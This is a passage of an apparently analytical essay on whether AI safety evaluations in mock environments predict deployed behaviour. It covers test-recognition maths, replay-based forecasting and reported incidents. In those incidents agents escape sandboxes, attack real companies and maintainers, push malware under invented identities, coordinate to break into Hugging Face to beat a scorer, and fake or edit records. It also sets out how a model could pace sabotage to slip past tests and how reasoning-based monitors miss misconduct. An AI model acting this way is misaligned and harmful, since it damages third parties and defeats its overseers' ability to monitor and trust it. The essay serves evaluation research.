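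(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰ × 10,000p.

This is greatest when p is 1/1,001. The assistant then has a 37 percent chance of passing every test, and if it passes, it sabotages about 10 of the 10,000 tasks. An assistant that could always tell tests from real tasks would sabotage all of them. In this example, extra tests reduce the harm without making detection more likely. With 10,000 tests instead of 1,000, the worst-case assistant would still pass 37 percent of the time, but would then sabotage only about one task.

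The result depends heavily on the model's goal. If the assistant valued an honestly completed task even a thousandth as much as a sabotaged one, its best choice would be never to sabotage. But if it needs only one successful sabotage, its best choice is to sabotage about 1 in 4,200 tasks, which gives it a 79 percent chance of passing all 1,000 tests and a 72 percent chance of both passing and succeeding. So doubt restrains a model much less when one act is enough, as it might be for an escape. The model would also have to keep to such a rate without writing down a plan that its monitors could read.

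Some writers want to use this effect deliberately. *Deliberate Epistemic Uncertainty* proposes keeping a model permanently unsure whether any interaction is real. Mental Maths Mentor (2026), in *A Neglected Alignment Strategy*, argues that a system's uncertainty about whether it is in a simulation pushes it toward cooperation, and that this push is stronger for more intelligent systems. A 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Distinguishing test from training*, argues instead that the truth gets harder to hide as a system gets smarter. Its author thinks that anyone who understood a superintelligent system well enough to keep fooling it could build one that didn't need fooling.

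The 2022 objection is about superintelligence. It suggests that doubt will be a weaker restraint on the systems that could do the most damage, but it doesn't show that doubt fails to restrain today's models.

Doubt about whether a setting is real can also make a model less careful. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) gives a preliminary explanation of incidents in which the company's models acted on real systems during tests. The prompts had said that the environment was simulated, and the models may have explained away evidence that it wasn't. Teaching every model that its surroundings may be staged could therefore restrain a scheming model but make one that is just trying to finish a task more reckless.

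### Containment against realism

After those incidents, Anthropic asked outside evaluators to run their hacking tests in sealed environments, without internet access by default, and to have monitors end any run that goes out of bounds. UK AISI described security changes to its own evaluations on October 1, 2026. Such limits make tests safer but can also make them easier to recognize as tests, because they then differ more from a deployment without those limits.

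The earlier example can illustrate the downside of this. Suppose a badly disposed model would spot a loosely contained test 10 percent of the time and a tightly contained one 90 percent of the time. If there is a 10 percent chance that the model is badly disposed, the loose test has a 9 percent chance of provoking a real attempt at harm, and the tight test has a 1 percent chance. Suppose also that loose containment fails against one attempt in 10 and tight containment against one in 1,000.

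| Containment | Chance that the test itself causes harm | Chance that a model that passes is badly disposed |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 0.9% | about 1% |
| Tight | 0.001% | about 9% |

The tight test is 900 times safer, but passing it proves very little. The test can expose a bad model only when the model attempts harm, which is also when containment can fail, so making the test safe conflicts with making it informative.

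Some safeguards avoid much of this conflict because the model doesn't encounter them until it does something wrong. Lu recommends silent monitoring during evaluations, and Anthropic built a classifier that blocks escape attempts before the command runs. But these safeguards have to detect a dangerous action in time, while removing internet access works even if nobody notices the attempt.

Developers can also make deployment more like testing by putting similar limits on deployed models. A restriction that is common in real work is weak evidence of a test. Anthropic already uses isolated environments or automatic checks for the most autonomous agents it runs internally. However, these limits reduce what a deployed agent can do, and any power it keeps that can't safely be included in a test still distinguishes deployment from testing.

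## Forecasting deployed behavior from replayed conversations

The last premise of a transfer argument is that the tested conditions are representative of those that will arise. Evaluators often violate this premise on purpose by filling their tests with the situations most likely to provoke misbehavior. They can still use such a test to estimate how often the model will misbehave in the real setting if they know how common each kind of situation is there.

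### Reweighting a mock result

The calculation multiplies the misbehavior rate in each kind of situation by that kind's share of real cases, then adds up the results:

real rate = Σ (real share of kind k) × (mock rate in kind k).

Statisticians call this a transport formula. Suppose that half of the cases in a mock environment are impossible tasks, on which a coding agent fakes a solution 30 percent of the time. The other half are ordinary tasks, on which it does so 0.1 percent of the time. The overall mock rate is about 15 percent. If only 1 percent of real tasks are impossible, the estimated real rate is

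0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.4%.

Impossible tasks still account for three-quarters of the misbehavior in this estimate, so the estimate depends heavily on how common they are among real tasks. If 2 percent of real tasks are impossible, it rises to 0.7 percent.

The formula assumes that the rate within each kind of situation is the same in both settings. That may be false if, for example, real users answer questions when the agent gets stuck, or if the agent recognizes the mock tasks as tests. If the agent faked only 10 percent of real impossible tasks, the true rate would be 0.2 percent. The evaluators must also have tested every kind of situation that arises in the real setting, since they have no rate to enter for a kind they left out.

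### Replaying real conversations

Evaluators seldom have a full list of the situations a model will meet, let alone their shares. OpenAI avoids needing one by taking its test cases from real use, which is close to what Brunswik meant by representative design. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how they forecast a new model's behavior in ChatGPT:

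1. They take a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with an earlier model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehavior.
4. They fix a grading procedure for each kind of misbehavior and record its rate as the forecast.
5. After release, they apply the same procedure to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

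Because the sample is random, each kind of request appears about as often as it did in real use, so the results don't need reweighting.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and users who had not agreed to share their data, so the forecasts don't cover these. The new model writes only one reply per conversation, so the method can miss problems that develop as a user and the new model respond to each other. However, early experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts.

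For GPT-5.4, the team forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehavior. They registered a first set of forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered their main forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. For earlier models, they worked out afterwards what the method would have predicted.

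### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues first checked whether the simulation could predict if a problem would become more or less common. They compared it with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", real prompts that had led models to misbehave. Both methods covered nine categories of forbidden content across three releases. In the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation got the direction right 12 times (92 percent) and the challenging prompts 7 times (54 percent).

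Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were in the extremism category, where no model failed any of the prompts, so they predicted no change. Without extremism, the score is 9 out of 10 against 7 out of 10 for the challenging prompts, a difference that could easily be chance. It is still fair to count those three misses, because a test that no model fails is a poor forecasting tool.

Predicting exact rates is harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a typical error of a factor of 1.5, and most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. The table shows some of the best and worst forecasts for GPT-5.4, in cases per 100,000 replies.

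| Misbehavior | Previous model's rate | Forecast | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Across all the releases, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is partly to be expected, because some kinds of misbehavior are far more common than others under every model. Reusing the previous model's rates as the forecast would also get much of that pattern right.

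Williams and colleagues predicted that the simulation would beat this simple method, but it did not. Its forecasts were closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in only 3 of the other 9. This suggests that it is most useful when behavior changes a lot, though developers don't learn which rates changed until after release.

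The largest error was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic while acting as though it had searched the web. The actual rate was 21 times the forecast. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4, which would have reproduced the real rates if the simulation were perfect. The largest errors appeared in this test too. Using the older model's conversations mattered much less, and with a perfect simulation the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team suspects the main problem was that it generated replies with different software from the live service, which it has since fixed.

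The shares in the transport formula were roughly right, so the premise of representative conditions held up fairly well. The premise of harmless differences failed because some of the rates within each kind were wrong. Replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations resembles the paired trials that roboticists use to correct a simulator, but developers can do this only for a model they have already released.

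Even a perfect forecast could soon be out of date. In the typical category, the rate varied more over the weeks of one model's deployment than between that model and the next. OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during those weeks, which may explain some of the variation.

Replayed conversations can also reveal problems that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1, and the automated audit would have found it before release. But this is only one success, identified in hindsight, and the behavior was fairly common.

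The replays also look much less like tests than ordinary evaluations do. GPT-5.2 labeled 5.12 percent of the replayed conversations as evaluations, compared with 5.38 percent of real conversations and at least 98.9 percent of transcripts in each group of traditional tests. Test recognition should therefore distort these chat forecasts very little. A model might still be able to tell a replay from the original if it compared them directly.

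### Simulated tools for coding agents

Replaying an agent's work is harder than replaying a chat, because the agent's next step depends on files, servers and other things outside the conversation. Developers often cannot restore all of these to their earlier state, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems would be too risky.

Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model write the tools' responses, much as the auditor does in Petri. They gave this simulator the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past commands and their results, and read-only access to network services. The original record also helps the simulator reproduce temporary failures, which matter because unexpected tool errors often lead agents to misbehave.

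The team tested the simulator on about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. A judge model saw the start of a task and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time without the aids and 49.5 percent of the time with all four, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. The team had tuned both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds. In later tests with a newer judge, the figure was 42 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra, so the simulated continuations were still hard to detect, but the judge did better than guessing.

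Some evidence suggests that agent forecasts hold up too. In its system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports that Sol took seriously misaligned actions, such as deleting cloud data without approval, more often than GPT-5.5 in the simulation. Monitoring of Sol's use inside the company found an increase of similar size. However, some of the replayed tasks came from an early version of Sol, so the forecast did not rely only on an older model's records. OpenAI also could not fairly check its earlier ChatGPT forecasts for GPT-5.5 because it had since changed the simulation, and a forecast fixed in advance is of little use if the developer can no longer repeat the measurement behind it.

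OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged 34 serious cases for Astra and 73 for Sol, a gap too large to attribute to chance. This result calls for caution because Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in 9.6 percent of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol and 0.76 percent in the original records. The original records came from several models, so part of the difference between Astra's rate and the original rate may come from Astra itself and not from the simulation. OpenAI found a similar reduction in serious cases after excluding every task where either model mentioned a test, but this does not rule out that Astra recognized some tests without mentioning it.

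The monitor also judges misconduct from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to write down incriminating information. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from the monitor missing misbehavior.

### A version for outsiders

Outside evaluators, who cannot see private ChatGPT conversations, can replay public ones instead. WildChat contains a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, released with the consent of users who received free access to ChatGPT in return. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 of them with each of three newer models. Their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. Their predictions of which of two models would misbehave less were right 63.9 percent of the time, which is not much better than chance.

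Public chat data are much weaker for predicting how agents behave. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, found that errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most connected with agents' work as in the others. We would expect this from the transport formula, because WildChat consists mostly of short chats and has few situations where such failures could arise.

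Sheahan and Carroll also compared WildChat with Petri, which uses invented scenarios meant to draw out high-stakes misconduct. The two methods ranked 53 of 55 pairs of models in the same order. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also governs behavior when the stakes are high, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common faults, such as giving in to users too easily. Sheahan and Carroll do not know which explanation is right. Until someone finds out, the agreement is weak evidence that either method can rank models by their risk of causing a catastrophe.

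### Failures too rare to sample

OpenAI says that its method cannot be expected to measure behavior that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Consider a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a simulation of one million is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 10%.

A model that fails this way once in ten million conversations would do so about 100 times in a billion. The developer would need to simulate about 30 million conversations for a 95 percent chance of producing even one case, and the audit would then have to notice it. For GPT-5.4, the team assumed only that its audit would catch any new problem that occurred at least ten times in the sample. By the team's standard, finding a problem this rare would take about 200 million conversations.

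Researchers can get more information from each conversation by estimating how likely it is to produce a failure, even if none occurs in the test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this the elicitation probability of a query. A few queries often account for much of the risk. They found that the highest probabilities rise in a regular way as the number of queries grows, so they fitted a line to the ten highest in a small test and extended it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. But they assumed that the test and deployment queries came from the same distribution, and their method cannot correct for an unrepresentative test sample.

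As another approach, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky situations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 gives an agent access to a password it should not use, and the agent misuses it one time in 1,000, for an overall rate of one failure in ten million conversations. A random sample of a million conversations would include only about 100 such situations. If the developer instead collected 10,000 of them, it would expect about ten failures, and could multiply the failure rate in those situations by 1/10,000 to get the overall rate. This is the transport formula again, and it works only if the developer has guessed correctly where the failures occur. The developer would also have to search about 100 million conversations to find 10,000 such situations.

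*PosteriorBench* (2026) measures how efficiently methods generate realistic examples of a rare behavior. None of the earlier training methods it covers beat the simple baseline of sampling from the model until some real examples appear, then training a copy of the model on them. For a one-in-ten-million failure, even collecting those first examples would be slow.

### Situations that no old record contains

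More sampling does not help with situations that have never occurred. Old conversations show what people asked of an older model, but people may give a more capable model larger tasks and more access. Williams and colleagues warn that their results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what models can do.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a change in an internal model built to work for long periods. In one task, the model had to improve the training of a small language model and post its results only to the company's Slack. The benchmark's public instructions said to post them to GitHub, and the model followed those instead. The sandbox blocked outside access, so the model spent an hour finding a flaw in it. Earlier models had given up at that point. A tool simulator can copy the original tool results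 only while the new model takes roughly the same steps as the old one, and after that it has to make results up.

OpenAI's existing evaluations had not captured such failures. OpenAI paused access to the model and built new evaluations from what it had seen, and it reports that improving the model's results on them led to safer behavior in deployment. If so, this is evidence that results from a mock environment can carry over to a real one. The claim is plausible, since an evaluation based on a real incident starts from a situation known to arise. But OpenAI gives no figures for the effect, and it also added monitoring and changed the model's training in other ways, so we can't tell how much the evaluations contributed.

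An evaluation based on one incident may also be a poor guide to the next. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and planted a shortcut on a system outside the assigned target. Sol attacked that system in 55.4 percent of runs and Astra in none. In the replayed coding tasks, which covered a much wider range of situations, Astra's serious cases fell only by about half. AISI ran simulations based on real incidents in which models had attacked open-source software projects. Astra made such attacks in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. A developer who relied only on the planted-shortcut test could have concluded that Astra no longer attacked systems outside its assignment.

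## What happened when test environments turned out to be real

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and AISI each found that agents under test had attacked real companies or people. These incidents are accidental checks on whether results from mock environments hold in real settings, because they show what some models did when a supposedly mock exercise had real consequences.

### Hacking exercises with an open path to the internet

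On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated test. Anthropic then searched 141,006 runs of its own hacking tests in which a model could have reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the three incidents it found. In August the company found a fourth among transcripts that its first search had missed. A later scan of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

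All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by the same outside partner, Irregular. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them a way to reach it. No prompt specified which systems the model could attack. The models also ran without the filters that normally block hacking in released versions.

| Model | What it did to real systems | How it described the target | Why it stopped |
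|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outside machine and read one person's information | Part of the exercise | It used up its budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Copied and altered a company's user records | A real company that was part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's database | A simulation | The session timed out |
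| Internal research model | Broke into one outside system | A replica of the internet, until near the end | It recognized a real company |

For capability, the incidents support the premise that the mock and real tasks are the same, at least when the target is poorly defended. In the three incidents that Anthropic described in July, the models got in with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The lack of active defenders in mock exercises also seems to have mattered little, since neither of the two affected organizations that Anthropic first reached had noticed anything. By contrast, the security systems of the public software registry PyPI removed Mythos 5's package within an hour, though 15 systems had already installed it.

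### The explanation that Anthropic withdrew

In July, Anthropic attributed the attacks mainly to the prompts, which had told the models that they had no internet access. The models therefore mistook the real systems they found for parts of the exercise. Anthropic called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It found it encouraging that the internal research model, the newest of the three it had studied, stopped on its own.

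The explanation matters for the premise that models act the same way in mock and real settings. If Mythos 5 sincerely believed the internet was a simulation, its attack shows how it acts when it is wrong about its surroundings, but not how it treats people it knows are real. If it had good reason to think the targets were real and attacked anyway, then a model's remark that "this is a simulation" also does little to excuse what it does in a mock environment.

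In September Anthropic withdrew its July interpretation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It now attributes the attacks to biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and to recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. It changed its view after experiments on the recorded runs. Many of these experiments used resampling, in which the researchers reran a model from a chosen point in a transcript, sometimes after editing what it had seen.

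### What Mythos 5 wrote and what it did

During its run of 1,881 actions, Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. To find out whether it could have recognized its mistake, Anthropic showed each result from the run separately to fresh copies of the model and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79 percent of the results to be real. During the run itself, the model had clearly labeled results as real in only three cases, or 1 percent of its actions. In 72 percent it described the results as part of the simulation, and in the rest it didn't address the question.

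The design of the comparison explains part of this gap. The copies were answering a direct question, while the original was working on a task. The copies also hadn't read the prompt that ruled out internet access. Designers of hacking exercises add realistic details on purpose, so a model that has read such a prompt has some reason to discount those details. If the designers could fake everything convincingly, a hundred realistic details would be no stronger evidence of a real environment than one.

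Another experiment is harder to explain that way. Anthropic paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model had committed to publishing the malicious package, it acknowledged that they might in about 88 percent of its answers. By action 250 the figure had fallen to about 15 percent, and it was near zero when the model published the package, around action 1,400. The prompt stayed the same throughout, while evidence that the internet was real accumulated. A fair reading of that evidence should have made the model less sure that it was in a simulation.

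Mythos 5's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. At the same point, it acknowledged possible harm 13 percent of the time when asked normally and 27 percent when the researchers presented the question as a private note that operators wouldn't see. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took back the admission in 56 percent of cases and stopped or scaled down in 7 percent. The dependence on audience should worry evaluators who measure evaluation awareness by asking the model.

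In the most informative experiment on transfer to real settings, Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the point where it was about to commit to its plan, adding signs that the system was real, such as genuine-looking certificates. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but it acted outside the sandbox in about 45 percent of reruns with or without the added signs. Anthropic then inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet. After that, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22 percent of reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

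The earlier formula for the effect of evaluation awareness treats belief as all or nothing, and Mythos 5 shows why that can mislead. Its conduct barely changed as its suspicion grew, but changed sharply once it had no doubt that the setting was real. The premise of same conduct therefore held over a wide range of uncertainty but failed at certainty. For a model like this, a mock environment that leaves some doubt could be a fair guide to a real setting that does too, but it would overstate the harm in a setting that is unmistakably real. A schemer would do the opposite, behaving well while in doubt and doing harm once it was sure.

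These reruns have their own weaknesses. They started from a transcript that already contained bad conduct, which the model may simply have continued. In the longer reruns, another Claude model made up the results of each command, so these experiments on a real incident took place partly in a mock environment.

Anthropic also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 19 percent of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 referred to a simulation, the translation contained some sign that the environment was real. But these translations can contain fabricated details, and Anthropic regards the result as weak evidence.

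In a simpler test, the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90 percent of reruns when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55 percent when it had taken one more turn since the reminder, and in 40 percent when it had taken three. A short mock test that states the rules and immediately offers a temptation would therefore overstate how well the model behaves in a run that lasts many hours. This weakens the premise that test conditions are representative, because agents increasingly do long jobs while many tests are short.

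### Permission, and a way to stop

Opus 4.7 was given a fictional company as its target in an exercise. When it got nowhere, it found a real company with almost the same name and targeted that instead. When Anthropic paused the run and asked, Opus 4.7 said in 89 percent of its answers that the company was real, and in 75 percent that it had authorization to be there. When the researchers then asked who had granted the authorization, it always conceded that it had none.

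Making the company look more real had no effect. The model engaged with the real system in 69 percent of unedited reruns and in 67 percent of reruns with a registration record showing that the business was years old. A notice on the system forbidding access cut the rate to 23 percent, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read and changed nothing. When the prohibition came in a note from the operator, the rate fell to zero.

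This is a reason to be cautious about the premise that differences between mock and real environments are harmless. Evaluators put much of their effort into making mock environments look real, but for Opus 4.7 that didn't matter. Its behavior depended on whether anything in the environment, such as a notice, denied it permission. Real companies often have such notices, so a mock company without them would make the model look more dangerous than it is. Putting a prominent notice on every machine would make it look safer than it was in April.

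The internal research model seemed at first to be the reassuring case, because it recognized a real company and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from that point for up to ten actions, it stopped in only 5.5 percent of reruns. If each stretch of ten actions offered an independent chance of that size, the model would have had a 43 percent chance of stopping within 100 actions:

1 − (1 − 0.055)¹⁰ ≈ 0.43.

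If the chances were not independent, it might have continued indefinitely, and Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Either way, the July post had presented what was probably a lucky run as somewhat reassuring.

Signs that the company was real affected this model's behavior. It never stopped when the researchers replaced the real company's name with a fictional one, and it always stopped when they started its reasoning with a statement that the company was real. Its original target had shut down automatically after 24 hours, leaving it with nothing legitimate to attack. When Anthropic added instructions that let it end a broken task without penalty, it did so in every rerun within four turns of finding the target gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times, but the command didn't work.

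So some of the harm came from the agents having no way to end a task they couldn't finish. In ordinary office work, an agent in that position can usually tell somebody. Although the victims were real, the runs were still hacking exercises, and an evaluator who wants to apply their results to everyday deployment has to argue again that the test conditions are representative.

### What the earlier tests had missed

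Anthropic's pre-release audits gave no warning of misalignment this severe. They covered many situations but were not representative of the kind that arose. Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that combined mixed signals about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution.

The audits had also influenced which version of Mythos 5 Anthropic released. The company had trained one version on tasks designed to teach proper limits, such as an impossible job that rewarded the model only for accepting failure, and another version without them. The version without these tasks scored slightly worse in the audits, but the difference was within the variation Anthropic had seen between earlier training runs. Employees found this version much more usable, so the company chose it. Anthropic now considers leaving out the tasks a mistake. In a later test of biased reasoning,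 scored from 1 (best) to 10, the released model had a median of 4, and a version trained with more of the tasks had a median of 2. Nobody knows how the rejected version would have behaved on the open internet, but a difference that looked like noise in the original audits may have been important in situations they left out.

Anthropic then used its automated auditor to rebuild the incidents as mock environments. In the main replica, the model works on a capture-the-flag exercise that it can solve only by going outside the permitted systems, onto a simulated internet. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system, in 82 percent of 150 runs. Opus 5 did so in 31 percent and Mythos 5.1 in 33 percent. Anthropic also used a second set of scenarios, about ordinary programming and data work, to measure how often a model tried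 to cross the boundary of its sandbox.

| Model | Severely harmful action in the hacking replica | Attempted sandbox escape in other work |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The high figure for Mythos 5 suggests that the replica partly reproduced the real incident. The replica was a poorer match for Opus 4.7, which attacked a real company in four runs but scored lower in the replica than either of the newest models. Anthropic also reran models from the point where Opus 4.7 had found the real company. Mythos 5.1 held back about 82 percent of the time, Opus 5 about half the time and Opus 4.7 itself about 17 percent. The newest models therefore look safer than Opus 4.7 in the reruns but less safe in the replica. Anthropic says the replica's results depend on details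 of the auditor and is wary of using them to rank models precisely.

A deeper problem with the replica is that a model could have good grounds for thinking it was fake. In every run where a model did severe harm, it had written that the situation was fake in some way. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76 percent of its harmful runs, and in the other 24 percent it accepted that the systems were real but took the people for bots or actors. Statements like these were mistakes on the real internet but correct in the replica, where the auditor had written the human messages.

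The same rate of harm in the replica is therefore compatible with very different rates in a real setting. Suppose that Mythos 5.1 called the replica fake in 80 percent of runs and did severe harm in 41 percent of those runs and in no others, which gives its overall rate of 33 percent. If it called the real internet fake in only 20 percent of runs, and did harm in the same share of those, its real rate would be about 8 percent. If it called the real internet fake in 80 percent of runs, its real rate would be 33 percent. Tests in the replica can't distinguish these cases, because they contain no real internet for the model to misjudge. The auditor also tries to provoke misconduct, and nobody knows how often impossible tasks of this kind come up in deployment.

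Automated judges can make a similar mistake. One of Anthropic's monitors checks completed transcripts for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1 percent of Mythos 5's actions in the real incident, because the model's written reasoning presented the activity as permitted. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. A judge that relies on a model's reasoning to score its behavior in a mock environment could likewise pass a reckless model.

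### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents attacked a real company because they knew they were in a test. Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident, which they describe in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). It began when OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a specified flaw in a program. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible, and many of the agents given those tasks looked for a way to cheat.

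The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and roughly 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the correct answers without solving the tasks, but they expected the scorer to read their transcripts and disqualify them. They hoped to find clues about the scorer in records held by Hugging Face. As Wijk and colleagues understand it, OpenAI had never implemented the check that the agents were trying to defeat.

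The agents realized that the attack was out of scope and unethical. They joined anyway, because they thought the group's research on cheating would be useful and were inclined to help their peers. This case bears on the premise of same conduct. A model that recognizes a test might conclude that nothing is at stake or that its score is at stake, and discussions of evaluation awareness usually treat these conclusions together. These agents cared about the score, so recognizing the test gave them a reason to do harm. They would lack that reason in a deployment without a scorer, though an agent with an impossible job and a demanding user might have another reason to do harm.

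The attack also damages the same-task premise, because most mock environments test one agent at a time. The group reached goals that single agents of similar ability probably could not have reached, partly because some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. More than 90 percent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack quickly joined in, but their decisions weren't independent. They were reading the same messages, and a single coordinator, while active, issued about a tenth of the board's assignments. The incident is therefore closer to one observation than to 700 for estimating how often such an attack would happen.

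Some agents also tampered with the records that investigators depend on. In about 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, an agent at some point made it look as if it had run a different command. The cases were small, and the agents were trying to fool the scorer rather than people, but an evaluator who read such a transcript would still be misled about what happened.

Anthropic also built a simplified replica of this attack. None of its production models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained to cheat on graded tasks did so in 38 percent of runs. This fits the idea that cheating learned in training can spread to worse conduct. The production models' result is only weak evidence that they would have stayed out of the real attack. Anthropic reports no runs of the replica with the OpenAI models that had taken part, so we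 don't know whether even those models would have attacked the simulated company.

### The British case

AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access so that they could download tools. It ran seven models on two cyber ranges, for 122 runs in all. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations, all between July 25 and 28. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

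In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. When somebody challenged the code in public, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes its reply to a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair". Anthropic later judged the behavior severe, according to *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026).

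Anthropic had found no attempt to conceal evidence in its own four incidents. The British case also involved Mythos 5 in a hacking exercise with real targets, but this time the agent tried to cover its tracks. Findings can therefore fail to transfer between two quite similar real settings, not only from mock environments to real ones, and even a perfect replica of one of Anthropic's incidents might not have predicted the deception.

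Unlike the other incidents, this case also includes a count of runs in which nothing went wrong. Mythos 5 took an unsanctioned action in 9 of its 43 runs (21 percent), and Sol did so in 1 of 35. The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. Still, 21 percent is far below the 82 percent that Anthropic later measured for Mythos 5 in its replica.

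One possible reason, based on the transport formula, is that every run of the replica lacked a permitted solution, while only some of AISI's did. In a number of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt led agents to think they couldn't solve the task within its limits. If Mythos 5 misbehaved at the replica's rate in those runs and never in the others, about a quarter of AISI's runs would have had to be faulty to produce the 21 percent rate. But AISI found that agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had the instructions they needed, so the impossible tasks can't be the whole explanation. The auditor's efforts to provoke misconduct may account for some of the rest, as may differences in the kinds of actions the two studies counted.

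AISI can't say when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world, and calls the evidence mixed. Its technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), describes the targets as "what were, in practice, real people and organisations", but that doesn't tell us whether the agents believed the targets were real. Because we don't know that, we can't tell from the British case whether agents behave the same way in mock and real settings.

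### Cases that investigators found by looking for harm

Anthropic had described similar biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier system cards. In a business evaluation, Claude Fable 5 found reasons to take part in price-fixing after calling it unethical. Claude Mythos Preview used low-level access to a computer's processes to search for users' login details. These cases were less serious, but they make it harder to attribute the summer's incidents solely to one badly configured set of exercises.

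All the serious incidents happened in hacking exercises, where the usual filters were off and the model had instructions to break into something. Anthropic thinks the same conduct is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to attack. Several models also crossed boundaries during everyday programming work in Anthropic's sandbox scenarios, which gives some reason for caution, but those scenarios were simulated.

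Apart from AISI's 122 runs, the evidence consists of cases that investigators selected because harm had occurred. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500, but this is not the rate at which Claude attacks real systems when it can. Calculating that rate would require knowing how many of the runs had an open path to the internet, and in how many of those the model noticed the path and left it alone. A run in which the model reached the internet, realized where it was and went back to its task would be the best evidence of safe conduct in a real setting, but a search for attacks would miss it.

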